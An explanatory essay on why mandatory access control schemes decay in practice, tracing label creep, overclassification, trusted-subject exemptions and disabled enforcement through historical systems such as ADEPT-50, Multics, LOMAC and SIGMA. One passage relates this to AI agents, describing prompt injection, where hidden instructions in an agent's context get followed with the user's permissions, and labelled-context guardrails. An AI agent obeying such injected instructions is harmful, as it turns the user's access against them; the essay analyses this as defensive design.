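# Why mandatory access control decays in practice, and what that predicts for AI agents

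## How mandatory access control works, and what it means for it to decay

Under mandatory access control (MAC), a computer system labels data and programs and enforces rules based on those labels, whatever the user wants. MAC took shape in the United States around 1970, when time-sharing computers first put people with different security clearances on the same machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) told the US Air Force that no system then available could safely hold secret files while people without clearance ran their own programs on it. The Air Force had to pay for separate machines or clear every user to the level of the most secret file, and Anderson thought a better design might cut the cost of running its classified computers by 20 to 40 percent. Multilevel security (MLS), which uses MAC to keep several secrecy levels apart on one system, was meant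 to be that design.

According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a 2005 description on a computer-security website, multilevel security (MLS) systems rarely gave the military services and intelligence agencies that bought them the degree of security they wanted. The rules behind these systems are short, and the same ideas now interest people who build AI agents, which read material from strangers and then act on a user's behalf.

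### Mandatory and discretionary control

Most everyday systems use discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who may read it. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains its weakness with three users. Tom owns a confidential file and lets Dick read it, but not Harry. Dick can copy the contents into a new file and, as its owner, let Harry read it. Even if Dick is loyal, he might use a text editor that Harry wrote, which can make the copy and grant Harry access while Dick types. Such a program, called a Trojan horse, does the job its user expects while secretly using that user's permissions for something else.

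MAC takes the decision away from owners and from the programs they run. Kenneth Biba drew the line in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the Air Force: no user can change a mandatory policy for as long as the object it protects exists, whereas users can redefine a discretionary policy at any time. Systems with MAC usually run both checks and allow an access only if both permit it. Suppose Tom's file carries a Secret label and Harry has no Secret clearance. Any copy that the editor makes from it will also be Secret, so Harry cannot open it, whatever permissions the editor hands out. (If Harry did have Secret clearance, MAC would not help Tom at all. Labels separate classes of people and data, and within a class the owner's choices still rule.)

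The rules restrict programs more tightly than people. Sandhu points out that the military trusts a cleared officer not to leak, so an officer with Secret clearance may write an Unclassified memo after logging in at the Unclassified level. Programs are not trusted in this way. The system cannot track what a program does internally, so it has to treat anything the program reads as something that may end up in anything it writes. This assumption is safe but very often false, and it causes much of the trouble with MAC.

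### Labels, their order and their join

A label is a mark on data or a program that gives its secrecy, trustworthiness or type. A military secrecy label consists of a level (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and a set of categories, each standing for a project or subject area. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. For example, (Top Secret, {A}) dominates (Secret, {A}) but not (Secret, {B}), so a person with Top Secret clearance for project A may not read a Secret paper from project B.

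When a program combines data with two different labels, the result is labeled with their join, the least label that covers both. The join has the higher of the two levels and all the categories from both labels. For example, the join of (Top Secret, {A}) and (Secret, {B}) is (Top Secret, {A, B}). If a personnel database has one category for salaries and another for medical records, a report that includes even one line from each may go only to readers cleared for both.

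The number of possible labels doubles with each added category, so four levels and eight categories make 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels. Sandhu describes a scheme of that size, based on common military practice, in which only 21 labels were in use. Apart from the top label, it combined categories only in twos and threes. A file that mixes projects in a way the scheme didn't plan for must therefore be given a wider label from the list, in the worst case the top one. Sandhu mentions that in some of the most sensitive systems, no individual holds the top clearance.

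### The rules for secrecy and for integrity

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula gave MAC its first formal model in the 1970s. Their model has two main rules. Under the first, called "no read up", a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's. Under the second, called "no write down", a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's. A program running at Secret can read an Unclassified weather report but not a Top Secret war plan, and it can add a line to the war plan but not to the weather report. The second rule stops Harry's editor.

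The Bell-LaPadula rules don't cover some leaks. For example, a Secret program can pass a message to an Unclassified program without writing to any file, by using up memory in a pattern that the Unclassified program can detect. This is called a covert channel.

Biba was concerned with integrity, meaning whether data and programs can be trusted. The MITRE report uses the example of a database of interstate transport routes, which many unimportant programs need to read and a few logistics programs depend on in a national emergency. No secrecy level suits this database, because everybody should be able to read it but almost nobody should be able to change it. Biba therefore reversed the secrecy rules. Under strict integrity, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. An unvetted program can read the routes but not change them, and the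 logistics program cannot load a routing routine of unknown origin.

Sandhu shows that the two models are mathematically the same except that their rules run in opposite directions, so a system that can enforce one can enforce the other. Designers who want both need two labels on every program and object, because with a single label for both, a program could access only objects whose label equals its own.

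### Labels that move

So far every program has run at a fixed label. But a session often begins with harmless material and turns to sensitive files later, so treating all of it as sensitive from the start would be wasteful. The high-water-mark rule raises the label as the session opens more sensitive files. It appeared in 1969 in Weissman's *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, which described a machine for classified government work. Each time a job opened a file, ADEPT-50 kept the higher of the job's recorded level and the file's level, and added the file's categories to the job's. Any new file took the accumulated label. Weissman compared the mark to the ring that the highest water leaves around a bathtub.

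Say an analyst opens an Unclassified address list, then a Secret cable, and then saves a short note drawn only from the address list. The note is labeled Secret, though it would have been Unclassified if the analyst had written it before opening the cable. Operations staff worried about overclassified files and security officers about underclassified ones. Weissman offered the rule as a clever way around this dispute, but conceded that it "tends to overclassify" files created late in a job. Weissman was reasoning from the rule's equations and had no count of files, so the paper shows the direction of the error but not its size.

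The MITRE report also describes the integrity counterpart, a low-water mark, in which a program's trust level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. A trusted program that reads one doubtful file can no longer write to the trusted files it needs, and Biba saw no way to recover except restarting the program. The report sets out several ways to avoid this, each with a drawback. Strict integrity stops the program from reading doubtful files, which puts many files out of reach. A looser "ring" policy permits all reads and restricts only writes, so the program itself has to check what it reads. Biba also described a version that records how far contamination may have spread but blocks nothing.

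Type enforcement is a form of MAC that uses a table, rather than ranked labels, to specify which types of program may use which types of object. It is the basis of SELinux, the best-known MAC system for Linux. Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995), in *A Domain and Type Enforcement UNIX Prototype*, call the program types domains. One table lists what each domain may do to each type of file, a second lists what it may do to other domains, and the system denies everything else. For example, a web server might be allowed only to read web pages and append to its own log, so an intruder who takes it over cannot reach the payroll.

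Types do not accumulate as a program reads, but the work shifts to whoever writes the tables. Badger and colleagues' sample policy for a small engineering organisation has five domains and four types, so its main table has 20 cells. With 200 of each, it would have 40,000. Badger and colleagues warned that the tables "can quickly become too complex" and designed a policy language to keep them manageable.

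### What the system has to trust

Anderson introduced the reference monitor, a component that applies the rules by checking every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. The trusted computing base is broader and includes everything whose failure could break the security policy: the monitor, the hardware beneath it, the tools that set clearances, and any program exempt from the checks. Anderson held that exempt programs are part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard as the rest of it. The Honeywell operating system GCOS III failed that test because most of it ran with memory checks suspended and, with its supporting software, it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze and test completely.

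But exemptions are hard to avoid, because some work requires breaking the label rules. A program allowed to break them is called a trusted subject. For example, an analyst might use one to remove the Secret paragraphs from a report and release the rest. Releasing it is a declassification, an authorised lowering of a secrecy label. The equivalent for trustworthiness is endorsement, such as when a reviewer checks a downloaded program and approves it for use on a critical system.

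Such steps are needed because the rules let information move only towards greater secrecy. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* contrasts this with military operations, where intelligence staff identify a target and tell the planners, who brief the combat units, who tell the support crews. Each group tends to work at a lower level than the one before, so every handover needs a declassification. Software is poor at deciding what is safe to release. A word-processor file may still contain text that its author believes deleted, and telling a Secret sentence from a harmless one takes some understanding of the subject. The theory offers little help here. Sandhu notes that designers typically treat release through a sanitising program as an exception outside the lattice, the mathematical structure formed by the labels and their joins. The computer scientist McLean (1987) argued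 that a model which never allowed labels to change would be too restrictive. A working system therefore contains exceptions from the start, and it is unclear how many more it will acquire.

### Decay and its four forms

MAC decays when the scheme remains on paper or in the product but protects less than it used to. A covert channel is not decay, since it was there when the system shipped, and neither is an open decision to remove the system. Cryptosmith distinguishes the MLS mechanism, which is the labels and rules, from the MLS objective, which is to keep information from people without clearance and deliver it to people with clearance. In a decayed system, the mechanism still runs but no longer achieves the objective. Failures to deliver information to cleared people matter here because people who cannot do their jobs have a reason to weaken the controls that keep it from uncleared people.

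Label creep is the accumulation of restrictive labels on data or sessions until legitimate work is blocked. A proof that labels can only rise under a given set of rules shows that creep is possible, but not how soon it will block legitimate work. Showing that requires records of labels over time and a count of refused actions that were harmless. Refusing to send a message that contains secrets is correct, so it doesn't count as evidence of creep. A growing list of trusted subjects is weaker evidence, because programs gain exemptions for other reasons too.

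Overclassification means giving information a more restrictive label than its content warrants. It can look the same as creep, as in the case of the analyst's note, but in creep the rules carry a label over from other data, while in overclassification a person or program chooses too high a label at the start. The best evidence of overclassification is an independent review of a sample of documents against the written criteria. A rising number of classified documents is weak evidence by itself, since there may be more secrets.

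A policy has become too complex when the people who maintain it can no longer predict what it permits. The number of rules measures a policy's size but doesn't directly measure how well those people understand it. A better measure is how many mistakes competent administrators make in experiments where they write a policy or say what an existing one allows. Analyzing a real policy and finding permissions that its writers never intended also gives better evidence than counting rules.

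Finally, administrators switch enforcement off. They may disable the system outright or put it in permissive mode, which logs violations but doesn't block them. On a smaller scale, an administrator may exempt one troublesome program, or a user may approve every warning without reading it. Settings collected from a representative sample of running machines would be good evidence of how often enforcement is off. Online advice to turn the system off shows that people are tempted to do so, but not how many do. Even good data on settings wouldn't show why an administrator turned enforcement off, since the reason could be label creep, an unreadable policy or an unrelated fault.

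### Why an agent's context resembles a process

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening an email, running a command or sending a file, and other software carries them out. Whatever the agent reads goes into its context, the text the model uses to choose its next action. An attacker can hide instructions in that text (prompt injection), and the agent may follow them with its user's permissions, much as Harry's editor ran with Dick's permissions. A labelled-context guardrail labels what an agent has read and uses the labels to allow or refuse its next action, as ADEPT-50 labelled a job by the files it had opened. It is hard to tell which passage in the context influenced which action, so a cautious designer makes the old assumption that everything the agent has read may flow into everything it writes.

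## Formal results: why labels rise and exceptions multiply

### Why a session's label can only rise

Label creep follows from the definition of the join, written ⊔. Suppose a session starts at label L₀ and reads items with labels a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Under the high-water-mark rule, its label after the first read is L₁ = L₀ ⊔ a₁. A join dominates both of its inputs, so L₁ dominates L₀. The same holds for each later read, so after any number of reads the session's label dominates all its earlier labels. Only a declassification can lower the label. Reading Unclassified material leaves a Secret session at Secret, because the join of the two labels is Secret.

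File labels rise along with session labels. The analyst's harmless note became Secret because the analyst had opened a Secret cable earlier. Any later session that reads the note will be labeled at least Secret, as will every file that session then creates.

In a scheme with four levels and eight categories, a session that starts at the bottom can rise at most 3 + 8 = 11 times, because each rise adds at least one level or one category. Each rise also reduces the number of labels the session can write to under "no write down". At the bottom, it can write to all 1,024 labels. At (Secret, {Crypto}), only two levels and the 2⁷ category sets that include Crypto remain, which makes 256 labels. Adding Nuclear halves that to 128.

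A program can lose write access to its own files when its label rises. Suppose it reads a file labeled (Secret, {Crypto}) and saves half-finished work in a temporary file, which takes the same label. It then reads a file labeled (Secret, {Nuclear}), and its own label becomes (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}). The system now stops it from adding to the temporary file, because someone cleared only for Crypto might later find nuclear secrets there. The program can still read the temporary file, and if its author planned for this case, it can continue in a new file at the higher label. On ordinary systems a program can normally keep writing to a file it created, so most software needs changes before it runs reliably under these rules.

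The join can also produce data that nobody is allowed to read. Myers (1999), in *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control*, gives the example of Bob, who prepares a tax return with a program that draws on its supplier's confidential database. The finished form depends on both Bob's finances and the database, so it carries the restrictions on both, and neither Bob nor the supplier can read it. Myers calls this "safe but not very useful". Bob can get the form only if the supplier judges that it reveals too little of the database to matter and releases it.

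In information-flow control (IFC), labels follow data through a computation and the system checks them where the data leaves. According to Myers, every practical IFC system has some means of declassification.

### How soon a session becomes restricted

In a simple model, the speed of creep depends on the share of items that are restricted. Suppose 5% of the items a session might read are restricted, and each read is an independent draw from the whole collection. The chance that a session is still unrestricted after n reads is then 0.95ⁿ, which is just below one half after 14 reads, about 36% after 20 and about 8% after 50. For nine sessions in ten to stay unrestricted through 50 reads, only about 0.2% of the items, or one in 475, could be restricted.

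Real reads are not independent. Even if 5% of reads are restricted, as in the model, the share of sessions that stay unrestricted depends heavily on how those reads are spread across sessions. People tend to work on one matter at a time, so restricted reads come in clusters. If 5% of sessions contain only restricted reads and the rest contain none, 95% of sessions stay unrestricted however long they last. At the other extreme, if every session of 20 reads includes exactly one restricted item, such as a contact list that everyone consults, no session stays unrestricted.

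People who know the rule can also adapt by opening the restricted file last or in a separate session. A raised label blocks nothing until the session needs to write somewhere lower, and some sessions never need to. The 36% is therefore not an estimate of how much work gets blocked.

### System Z and the right to change labels

Labels never fall on their own, so somebody needs the authority to lower them. The Bell-LaPadula rules do not determine who has it, and John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory proved this with a deliberately absurd system.

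Bell and LaPadula described a computer as a series of states, each recording which programs are using which files, and with what labels. A state is secure if it contains no read up, no write down and no access that the discretionary permissions forbid. Their Basic Security Theorem holds that a system is secure if it starts in a secure state and no step adds a forbidden access or keeps one that has become forbidden. Some people cited the theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model.

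In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean showed that the theorem gives no reason to believe the model's rules protect secrets. McLean replaced "no write down" with its reverse, so that a program could copy secrets into an unclassified file, and proved the same theorem for the new rules. The proof works for almost any definition of a secure state, because it shows only that a system that starts in a secure state and never moves to an insecure one stays secure.

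*Reasoning About Security Models* described the absurd system, System Z, two years later. Whenever a program requests access to a file, System Z lowers every program and every file to the lowest label and grants the request. A clerk without clearance who asks for the Top Secret war plan will get it. System Z is still secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, because everything is Unclassified by the time the clerk opens the plan, so no state contains a read up or a write down.

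McLean reports that some people responded with "Who cares?" Others held that the model tacitly includes a tranquility principle, which forbids changing the label of a file in use. Bell similarly objected that changing labels was not a valid operation in the model. McLean answered that the published model doesn't mention tranquility, and that one of the rules Bell and LaPadula wrote for Multics, an operating system of the time, violates it.

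Security engineers now distinguish two versions of the principle. Under strong tranquility, labels never change while the system is running. This rules out System Z, but it also rules out the high-water mark and any declassification. Under weak tranquility, labels may change as long as no change violates a defined security policy. A session whose label rises as it reads can satisfy this, and so can a declassification that the policy allows. But the policy must then specify who may lower which labels and on what grounds, and the two Bell-LaPadula rules don't cover that.

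McLean tried to repair the model by defining secure steps as well as secure states, but was still uneasy with the result. Under the new definition, a file's label could fall whenever nobody had the file open. Letting a program's label fall freely is dangerous if the program retains what it has read, and if it retains nothing, there is no reason to stop it from writing to a lower level later. McLean suggested that models might need a security officer with a specific power to downgrade.

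Myers proposed instead that each owner of data may lift only the restrictions that owner imposed. The tax software's supplier could lift its own restrictions on Bob's form without exposing Bob's finances to anyone else. This removes the need for one official everybody trusts, but Myers did not say how an owner should decide when a release is safe.

### Programs that revoke their own access

The low-water mark lowers a program's trust level as it reads, which has well-documented side effects. Stony Brook University Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* describes the main one, self-revocation, in which a program loses permissions because of its own downgrade and then fails in ways its developers did not plan for.

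Tim Fraser of NAI Labs ran into the problem while building LOMAC, an add-on that brought low-water-mark protection to standard Linux. LOMAC has two levels, high for system programs and configuration files and low for users' files and everything from the network. A high program that reads anything low drops to low permanently, and a low program cannot modify high files.

In *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)*, a September 2000 message to a developers' mailing list, Fraser described what happened in early LOMAC prototypes when someone at the high level typed "ps auxw | less". The ps program lists what is running on the machine and sends the list through a pipe, a temporary connection, to less, which displays it. Both programs and the pipe started out high. But ps had to read some system information labeled low to make its list, so it dropped to low and could no longer write to the pipe. The user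 saw an empty display, even though nothing malicious had happened and LOMAC had applied its rules correctly.

Fraser first fixed this by treating all the programs in a job as a single subject. When ps dropped to a low level, less dropped with it, and LOMAC ignored the pipe between them, so the list appeared. This worked for commands typed by users but caused problems with some scheduled jobs, so Fraser tried a different scheme in the next version. The Stony Brook system, from 2014, tracks how information actually flows between programs and stops a program from opening a low file if the resulting downgrade would cut off something the program is using. The request still fails, but it fails when the program opens the file, which the program can handle more gracefully than a failed write halfway through its work.

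LOMAC also needed exemptions. In the message, Fraser wrote that compatibility had come first and quality of protection second. Even so, as Fraser (2001), in *LOMAC*, explains, the rules prevented several essential programs from doing their jobs:

- The program that obtains network settings takes them from a remote server and writes them into a protected configuration file.
- The system log collects messages from low programs in a high file.
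- Remote administration needs a high session that takes commands from the network.
- Software updates arrive as low files and have to become high ones, which is an endorsement.

LOMAC handled all four with a short list of trusted programs whose level never drops. Fraser acknowledged that if an attacker took over one of these while it was running at a high level, LOMAC would not stop it from damaging the protected part of the system. Better programming could not have removed these exemptions, because each job consists of carrying low data to a high place. A system with more such jobs will need more trusted programs, and each one adds to the trusted computing base. The manual page for DragonFly BSD's version, *mac lomac.4*, describes another relaxation, in which a program may start at a lower level and keep the ability to rise again.

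Fraser gave up protection elsewhere to avoid friction. An early version could run with three levels, which protected some users' files as well as the system's. But people then had to keep separate text editors open for files at different levels and choose the right one each time, so Fraser left the feature out. In the two-level version, users' files sit at the low level, where LOMAC does not protect them from a compromised server. Some friction remained because all temporary files were low, so the editor Emacs and the compiler gcc, which need them, could not run at the high level.

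### Leaks through the path a program takes

So far a session has been one unit with one label, and an obvious remedy is to track data more finely. If the system knew that the analyst's note drew only on the address list, it could leave the note Unclassified. The difficulty is that information can travel without anyone copying it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, illustrate this with a program much like the following, in which h is a secret that is either 0 or 1, and l is public:

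    l := 0
    if h = 1 then l := 1

At the end, l equals h, although no line copies h into l. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through the choice of which line to run.

A monitor that checks the program as it runs can catch only one of the two cases. When h is 1, the program tries to write to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, and the monitor blocks the write. When h is 0, the program skips the write, so the monitor has nothing to check, but anyone who sees that l is still 0 can conclude that h is 0. To prevent this, the monitor would have to work out what the program might have written on every path it did not take, which is not feasible during a run. The alternative is to keep the program's label high from the branch onwards, so a single test of a secret value restricts everything the program does afterwards.

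Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015) note in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* that allowing labels on stored data to change during a run makes the monitor reject fewer programs, but the label changes can themselves become a high-capacity covert channel.

Checking the program's text before it runs works better. A checker can examine both branches, reject a public write in either, and let the label return to its earlier value once the branches rejoin. This is safe if both branches always finish normally, because the program then reaches the next line whatever the secret was. If one of them might crash or run forever, reaching the next line reveals something about the secret. This remedy also needs program text with branches to examine, which a language model's processing of its context doesn't provide.

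### Why safe tracking over-labels

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it leaks secrets. If a program P handles no secrets and we add a final line that copies a secret to a public file, the new program leaks exactly when P finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. So every checker must miss some leaks, raise some false alarms or leave some cases undecided. A designer who refuses to miss any leak has to treat the undecided cases as leaks, and so puts restrictive labels on some harmless data.

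In *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues measured how often this happens in practice with a checker based on Jif, a version of Java with security labels. They ran the checker on six pieces of mature security software, three that log users in and three that perform cryptographic functions. They marked passwords, keys and similar data as secret and examined each alarm by hand, counting it as false if the program could never take the path in question.

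| | Alarms | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying of secrets | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit flows | 870 | 145 | 725 |
| Total | 887 | 162 | 725 |

About 82% of the alarms were false, and all the false ones concerned implicit flows. A checker that ignored implicit flows would have raised no false alarms here but missed 145 of the 162 real leaks. Most widely used tools ignore implicit flows, and King and colleagues suspect this is because of the work of sorting through false alarms.

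Most of the false alarms came from possible crashes. A Java program can stop with an error at almost any line, for example when it uses an object that doesn't exist. If such an error could follow a test of secret data, the checker must treat the crash as a possible leak of the secret. These errors, which Java does not require programmers to handle, caused 757 alarms, of which 706 were false. Ordinary branches caused 46 alarms, of which 14 were false. In one stretch of encryption code the checker flagged nearly every line, but King and colleagues verified by hand that none of those lines could fail.

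The study's sample is small, and the false-alarm rate for implicit flows ranged from 43% in password login to 97% in a hashing function. Jif's analysis of missing objects was fairly simple, so a better one would have removed some of the false alarms. On the other hand, King and colleagues chose software in which real leaks were likely, and they counted every technical leak as true, even one as minor as an encrypted message's size revealing something about the size of the original. The study also measured warnings to programmers, not labels on people's files, so its 82% is not a rate of label creep. But it does show that what a safe checker must assume can differ greatly from what a program really does.

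King and colleagues looked at Civitas, a remote voting system written in Jif with a little over 13,000 lines of code. It contained 568 empty error handlers, about one for every 23 lines, which catch an error and do nothing. The programmers added them to satisfy the checker. They named the error "imposs", for impossible, in 429 of the handlers and "unlikely" in 13. They were probably right in most cases, but they were relying on belief rather than proof. The programmers were researchers who had chosen a strict language for a security project, and they still needed hundreds of small exceptions.

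### The term "label creep" and what the proofs leave open

Weissman described label creep in 1969, before it had that name. Sabelfeld and Myers cite Dorothy Denning's 1982 textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* for the point that labels computed at run time tend to be too high. The phrase appears in Myers's 1999 thesis, in a discussion of ORAC, a 1990 model for documents whose originators control their release. ORAC let the labels of both programs and files rise without limit and had no declassification. Myers wrote of "a phenomenon called label creep", so the phrase was probably already in use. Sabelfeld and Myers's 2003 survey later defined it as the effect of labels that only increase.

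The survey concludes that creep makes systems that label data at run time "too restrictive to be generally useful", which goes further than the proofs do. The speed of creep in real work depends on which files people open together and how often they then need to write to a lower level. Whether the system is too restrictive also depends on how many refusals people will tolerate before they look for a way around it.

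The early literature offers little more than anecdote on that last point. Fraser wrote in 2001 that nobody had done a formal usability study of LOMAC, but described one case. The chief scientist at NAI Labs ran LOMAC on a workstation until a serious bug forced a temporary shutdown. Fraser fixed the bug, reinstalled LOMAC on the evening of January 31, 2001, and forgot to tell anyone. The scientist did not notice that LOMAC was running again until Fraser mentioned it 11 days later. The scientist had used the machine only lightly during those days, and LOMAC had just two levels and was designed to be unobtrusive.

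## Case histories of multilevel systems

### ADEPT-50 and files that only one person could open

ADEPT-50, which used Weissman's high-water-mark rule, had users in the Pentagon during the Vietnam War. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls commuting there from California every week in 1967 and 1968 to help military staff move classified databases onto it. The staff found its rules confusing and frustrating. The worst problem was that they could create or change a file, close it, and then find that they could no longer access it.

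Such a file took the session's accumulated label, and its list of permitted readers also shrank to the people who were on the lists of all the files opened in the session. Suppose Ann opens one file that Ann, Bob and Carl may read, a second that Ann and Bob may read, and a third that Ann and Carl may read. Only Ann is on all three lists, so only Ann can read whatever Ann saves next. According to Schaefer, the list rapidly shrank to a single name. (Weissman's 1969 paper gives a blunter rule, in which a new file starts with its creator as the only permitted reader. Colleagues are shut out either way.)

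This is first-hand testimony that accumulating restrictions stopped people from sharing their work. It doesn't show how much of the trouble came from secrecy labels, because the shrinking reader lists would have isolated files even if every label had stayed at Unclassified.

Accounts of how ADEPT-50 ended differ. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, reports that a 1969 review for the Air Force found its risks and limitations too great, and that several projects then dropped their plans to use it. Schaefer reports that it was in use well into the 1970s and was approved for classified work in the Pentagon and part of the intelligence community. Both accounts can be true, since sites that already had ADEPT-50 could have kept using it after other projects dropped their plans.

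### Multics, where the work flowed upward

Multics was an operating system that MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began in the 1960s and Honeywell later sold. Its best-known multilevel customer was the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon, where programmers with Secret clearances wrote models that analysts ran on Top Secret data. Roger Schell, the officer behind much of the Air Force's security research, persuaded the center to buy Multics. Honeywell added Bell-LaPadula labels and rules under the contract.

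Lipner cites informal reports that the mandatory controls were useful there. These are weak evidence, but the outcome is what one would expect from the rules, because the models moved from Secret to Top Secret, which needs no declassification, and everyone on the machine already had at least a Secret clearance.

Schell also wanted to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, a small core that does the reference monitor's job and little else. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully funded the work. The project, called Guardian, collapsed in 1976, early in the design phase.

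Honeywell shipped the mandatory controls to every Multics customer, including those who had not asked for them. Application developers therefore had to take the controls into account. Other vendors kept their security enhancements out of their mainstream products, so most programmers could ignore labels.

### The Military Message Experiment

Between May 1977 and September 1979, officers at the US Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii handled messages with SIGMA, an experimental system much like email. SIGMA imposed Bell-LaPadula rules on them as if it had a security kernel, although it ran on an ordinary operating system. This let its sponsors test how people worked under the rules before anyone had built a secure machine. *Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) describes the results.

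The designers abandoned a strict version of the rules after the first discussions with users. Under those rules, an officer who received a Secret message could not use the automatic reply function to send an Unclassified answer, because the function copies the subject and addressees from the original. Users found this unacceptable, so the designers added a trusted process that could write to a lower classification level, as long as the user confirmed each transfer by pressing a key.

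The confirmation key presses were meant to expose a program that tried to downgrade secrets without its user's knowledge. In interviews at the end of the experiment, few users understood this, and many thought the key presses were an unnecessary bother. Wilson and colleagues blamed staff turnover, weaker security training for newcomers, and the users' complete trust in computers. Everyone also worked inside a Top Secret area, so they thought less about security than people who deal with uncleared colleagues. Wilson and colleagues argued that the key presses still limited how much a malicious program could downgrade, even when the user didn't understand them.

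Other controls caused less annoyance. SIGMA made users choose a label before they wrote a message, and none of them found this a problem. But if the label turned out to be too high, lowering it meant reviewing the whole text, which was a nuisance, so a busy writer had a reason to leave it.

Verdicts on the experiment conflict. Wilson and colleagues judged the restrictions "tolerable" and thought they did not make the system less useful. Lipner writes that the experiment showed a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model to be "almost unusable" for this kind of work. Distinguishing the two designs resolves much of the disagreement. The users rejected the strict rules before the trial began and later tolerated a version with a built-in exception. Everyone in the building could work at Top Secret, so the trial provides little evidence about offices with mixed clearances.

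The experiment influenced later research at the Naval Research Laboratory. *A Security Model for Military Message Systems* sets out the security behavior that Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean wanted from the message application itself. Rules at that level can refer to messages, replies and releases, which match officers' work more closely than files and processes do.

### How the trusted part grows

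It is hard to build a multilevel system without a trusted process like SIGMA's. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, illustrate why with the print spooler, the program that queues documents for printing. The spooler has to read Top Secret documents, so it needs a Top Secret label. Under "no write down", it then can't add an Unclassified document to an Unclassified print queue. The builder can either run a separate spooler and queue for each label, which would take 21 of each in the scheme Sandhu described, or declare the spooler trusted and let it break the rule.

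Trusting the spooler makes the system easier to use but its security harder to check, because the spooler joins the trusted computing base and someone has to verify it along with the kernel. The same goes for backup programs and network interfaces. Other programs become trusted for efficiency. The scheduler, which shares out processor time, could schedule each secrecy level separately, but this can waste much of the machine's capacity. A scheduler that sees all levels wastes less, but a hostile program can use it as a covert channel.

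The amount of code mattered because verification was slow. A demonstration kernel that MITRE built for the Air Force had about 1,000 instructions. Wilson and colleagues put programs like SIGMA at around half a million, and thought it impossible to verify anything so large. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate from the early 1980s that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, one person would need between 667 and 2,000 working days to verify 4,000 lines. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel and never finished.

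According to Schaefer, builders eventually replaced the term "security kernel" with the vaguer "trusted computing base", and in doing so gave up Anderson's requirement that the trusted part be simple. They also began calling systems "trusted" instead of "secure". Neither Schaefer nor MacKenzie and Pottinger measured how one system's trusted part grew, so the evidence for growth comes from comparing early plans with later products.

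### SCOMP and the Orange Book

Honeywell's SCOMP (Secure Communications Processor) began as a companion to the version of Multics that Project Guardian never finished. It had its own security kernel and became the first system to earn the top rating in the Orange Book, the criteria that the US Department of Defense published in 1983 for evaluating commercial computers. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998.

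| Class | What it mainly added | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Permissions set by owners | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability and audit logs | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory rules | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory rules for all objects, and attention to covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A trusted part that meets the reference monitor requirements | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 4 |

B1 was nicknamed "training wheels". Vendors were expected to earn a C2 rating, add labels to reach B1, and then build the stronger systems that multilevel work needed. Few vendors went that far. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and some of those were new versions of products already rated. By 1990, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems rated B2 or above. That year Digital Equipment canceled its own high-security system because the market was too small. IBM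 had built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system but gave it away to a consulting firm.

The government also lowered its target to C2, a level with no mandatory access control. Its slogan in the late 1980s was "C2 by '92", and a 1987 policy required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information.

Slow evaluations discouraged vendors. Schaefer, who was chief scientist at the government's evaluation center, says the center took anywhere from weeks to years to rule on what an unclear requirement meant, and its rulings tended to add requirements as well as clarify them. By the time a product had its rating, the vendor was selling a version several releases newer. Some vendors gave up because their hardware had become obsolete during the evaluation.

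Many contracts also specified A1 for machines whose users were all cleared for almost everything on them, where B1 would have been enough. At least one required A2, a class that had been dropped before the criteria were published because nobody could meet it. One procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2, because only Multics qualified and the requirement would therefore have been anticompetitive.

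The evaluation center's own director and most of its office chiefs would not use any commercial product on the center's approved list, including the Multics machine it ran for its evaluators. Schaefer connects this to wider customer resistance to trusted systems, which had unfriendly interfaces and rules that confused new users.

SCOMP itself lasted, and military sites used it as a mail guard, which lets messages pass from a less secret network to a more secret one but not back. According to Lipner, its successor was the only system from the Orange Book's upper classes still on sale in 2014. Like the Pentagon's Multics, SCOMP did well at a job in which information mostly moved upward.

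### Workstations, warehouses and single-level networks

Compartmented mode workstations, which appeared in the late 1980s, put several levels on an intelligence analyst's screen at once. The analyst could read a Top Secret document in one window and write a Secret report in another, and the system kept the analyst from accidentally pasting from the first into the second. The workstations' designers returned to floating labels like those of ADEPT-50. Sun's Solaris later became a leading platform for such workstations, but by 2014 Lipner judged that its secure version was used only in some specialized national security applications.

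The Royal Air Force's Logistics Information Technology System (LITS) was a ten-year, £500 million project to manage stores at 80 bases. It had two levels: Restricted for goods such as jet fuel and boot polish, and Secret for special stores such as nuclear bombs. The builders began with a separate database for each level and connected them with a pump, a device that sends data from the lower level to the higher one.

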